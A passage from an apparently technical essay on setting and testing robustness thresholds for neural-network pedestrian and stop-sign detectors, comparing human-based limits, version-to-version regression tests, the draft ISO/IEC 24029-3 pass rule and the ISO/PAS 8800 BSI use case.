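If people average 80% over the whole range and the network's shortfalls average 8 percentage points, the network scores 0.9. A score of 1 means the network is at least as good as the average person at every level of change. No network fully matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency.

A score can show how far a network is from human performance, but requiring a score of 1 would bring back the zero-margin problem. Only shortfalls count, so random errors in the curves can't cancel out, and a network with exactly human performance would usually score slightly below 1. The score also gives equal weight to every level of visual change, so it isn't a violation rate for any real street. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can change the weights, for example to emphasise heavy snow for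 a network used in the Arctic.

These studies tested classifiers, but a pedestrian detector also has to locate people. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split object detection into finding an object and classifying what was found, and set a human-based requirement for each. In their framework, the precision of the whole task is the product of the two:

precision of detection = precision of localisation × precision of classification, given localisation.

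If neither factor gets worse under an alteration, the product doesn't either, but the product can rise even when one factor gets worse. For example, if localisation falls from 0.80 to 0.78 while classification rises from 0.90 to 0.93, the product rises from 0.72 to 0.725, although the network has become worse at finding objects.

Two person-detection networks had the same average precision of 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met the requirements, one scored 0.77 for localisation and 0.84 for classification, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second, with its higher localisation score, may be preferable for the pedestrian detector, because a car should brake for somebody in the road even if the network cannot reliably classify what it has detected.

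### A human limit for clothing colour

VIF suits changes that affect pixels across an image, such as noise and blur. A recoloured coat may cover only a small part of a street scene, so the visual change measured over the whole image could be close to zero even if the person has become hard to see. For the clothing test, it makes more sense to measure how often coat colour changes people's answers and use that rate as the violation limit.

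The tester would show the grey and red versions of each image to different participants, because somebody who has seen one version will know where to look in the other. But different participants also disagree about identical images. If each participant spots a given pedestrian 97% of the time, two of them will disagree in 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8% of cases. If they disagree in 7% of cases when the coats differ, a violation limit of 7% would mostly reflect lapses of attention, with coat colour accounting for only about 1.2 percentage points. The human experiment therefore needs a baseline arm, as the test of the network does.

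A limit based on human performance also permits human weaknesses. Drivers overlook people in dark coats at night, so a detector that is only as good as drivers could keep failing in conditions where pedestrians are already at high risk. Crowdworkers who see a photograph for a fifth of a second also aren't a very good model of drivers, who have longer to look but may be looking somewhere else.

### Comparing with an earlier version

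A developer who already has a detector on the road can require the next version to be no worse than the current one. This threshold needs no human experiment, and the tester can run both versions on the same counterfactual pairs.

Suppose the current detector has a violation rate of 3%, and the developer permits an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points. A new version that also has a rate of 3% can pass if the test is large enough. Passing shows that the update hasn't made the detector much worse, but the rate is still three times the 1% limit that the developer derived from the hazard target. A threshold based on the network's current accuracy has the same weakness, and so did DeepTest's tolerance, which was loosest for the least accurate network.

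The comparison can support a safety claim if there is separate evidence that the earlier version was safe. For example, if the earlier version had driven 30 million hours without a relevant injury, that record would support the target of one injury in 10 million hours. The record is evidence for the new version only if the new version is used in the same conditions and its violations are no more dangerous. Two detectors can both have a violation rate of 1% even though one fails mainly on distant pedestrians and the other on people directly in front of the car.

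The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under a procedure agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues analyse an approach that accepts an update if it is better than the reference on at least one measure and not worse by more than a margin on any other. If the reference is always the latest approved version, performance can decline step by step over repeated updates, an effect known in drug testing as *bio-creep*.

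With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, an update to the pedestrian detector could lower the share of pedestrians it finds by 0.4 points and still be accepted, as long as it improved something else, such as the number of false alarms. Ten such updates would lower the share by 4 points.

Comparing every update with the original version limits the total permitted decline to one margin, but later versions can lose earlier improvements because they only have to match the original. The chance of approving at least one bad update also grows with the number of updates, as it does with repeated tests of a retrained detector. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that performance regularly declined under policies that didn't control the error over the whole series of updates. Two policies that did control it limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

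### The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO/IEC 24029-3 is a planned international standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The December 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) defines *stability* as the ability to produce invariant output under specified changes to the input, and *sensitivity* as the ability to keep outputs, or the model's confidence, within a certain range when the input varies. These correspond roughly to label stability and bounded output change. The draft cites CheckList as an example of how to test stability and sensitivity. It also describes counterfactual pairs, which it calls minimal pairs.

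The draft contains no numerical thresholds. Developers must set their own before the assessment, based on the task, the conditions of use and good practice, and justify them in the documentation. If they have no threshold when the project starts, they must define one during development with reference to a baseline evaluation of performance, which could mean basing it on current accuracy. They must also test each part of the intended domain against its own threshold and include meaningful combinations of changes in the tests.

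These rules prevent a developer from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. The rule for passing is much weaker. Under the ISO draft, a system counts as robust in tests that count failures if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, with no required confidence level or minimum number of pairs.

With a 1% threshold, the pedestrian detector would pass after 20 pairs without a violation, because its measured rate is 0%. As shown earlier, this result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. The next table gives the chance of passing under the draft's rule for several true violation rates.

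| True violation rate | 20 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 97% |
| 1.2% | 79% | 30% | 24% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0% |

The detector in the first row is the only one that meets the limit, and it is more likely to pass with 20 pairs than with 100. A single violation fails the test at either size, so every detector is more likely to pass the shorter test. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to test as little as possible. With 1,000 pairs, clearly bad detectors fail, but one with a violation rate of 1.2% still passes about a quarter of the time.

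The draft has the same rule for losses of accuracy. With a threshold of 0.005, ResNet50 would pass the noise test because its measured loss is 0.0045, even though both upper bounds are above 0.005.

A developer can follow the draft and still run a sound test by choosing the threshold and the number of pairs together. In the earlier table for 50 attributes, a test that allows five violations in 1,049 pairs, a measured rate of 0.48%, shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. The developer can therefore set the threshold for the measured rate at 0.5%, fix the number of pairs at 1,049, and document that passing the test demonstrates a limit of 1%. It would be simpler if the standard required the upper confidence bound to be below the threshold.

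The wording could still change. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's copy of the ISO entry, but ISO's catalogue still listed the standard as under development in June.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the BSI use case

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts existing safety standards such as ISO 21448 to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications and is changing too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to build a safety argument for each project. The document has sections on the role of numerical targets and on designing thresholds.

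*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, shows how to apply the specification to a network that detects stop signs. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test case for an AI component. It also requires developers to justify their detailed safety requirements, report any conditions in which the system doesn't meet them, and provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Reliance on clothing colour would be an unintended property of the pedestrian detector, so an invariance test could contribute to that evidence.

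Hawkins derives the thresholds in the example by starting from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, then considering how many signs the car will encounter, how many frames it needs to recognise one, and how far away it has to start braking. The network must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames that contain one within 80 metres. This resembles the derivation from a hazard target, but Hawkins doesn't give the permissible number of misses or the arithmetic that leads to 95%.

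It is also hard to infer the number of missed signs from a percentage of frames. If the 95% applies to all frames together, a network can meet the requirement while missing one sign in 20 completely. Another requirement seems to permit a false stop sign in up to 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, that would be up to 18 false reports a minute, so the car's safety depends heavily on the software that combines the frames.

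Hawkins next turns these requirements into a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. This measure combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position into one number from 0 to 1. He notes that the developer must show that 0.90 is high enough to meet all the original requirements, since the combined score can be high despite a weakness in one of them. In this example, he doesn't specify a confidence level or the number of test images for this threshold.

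The network also has to reach 0.90 in each of several conditions, including rain, fog and glare. This limits how badly it may perform in each condition but not how much its output may change between conditions. It could miss different signs in clear weather and in fog and still reach 0.90 in both, so the requirement is no substitute for a test that uses counterfactual pairs.

For fog, Hawkins also wants evidence that the network spots stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. In tests with artificial haze added to the images, the chosen network stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. But the example has no data on how well drivers recognise stop signs at that level, so it's unclear whether the network matches them. An experiment like that of Hu and colleagues, with hazy road scenes instead of cars, could measure this.
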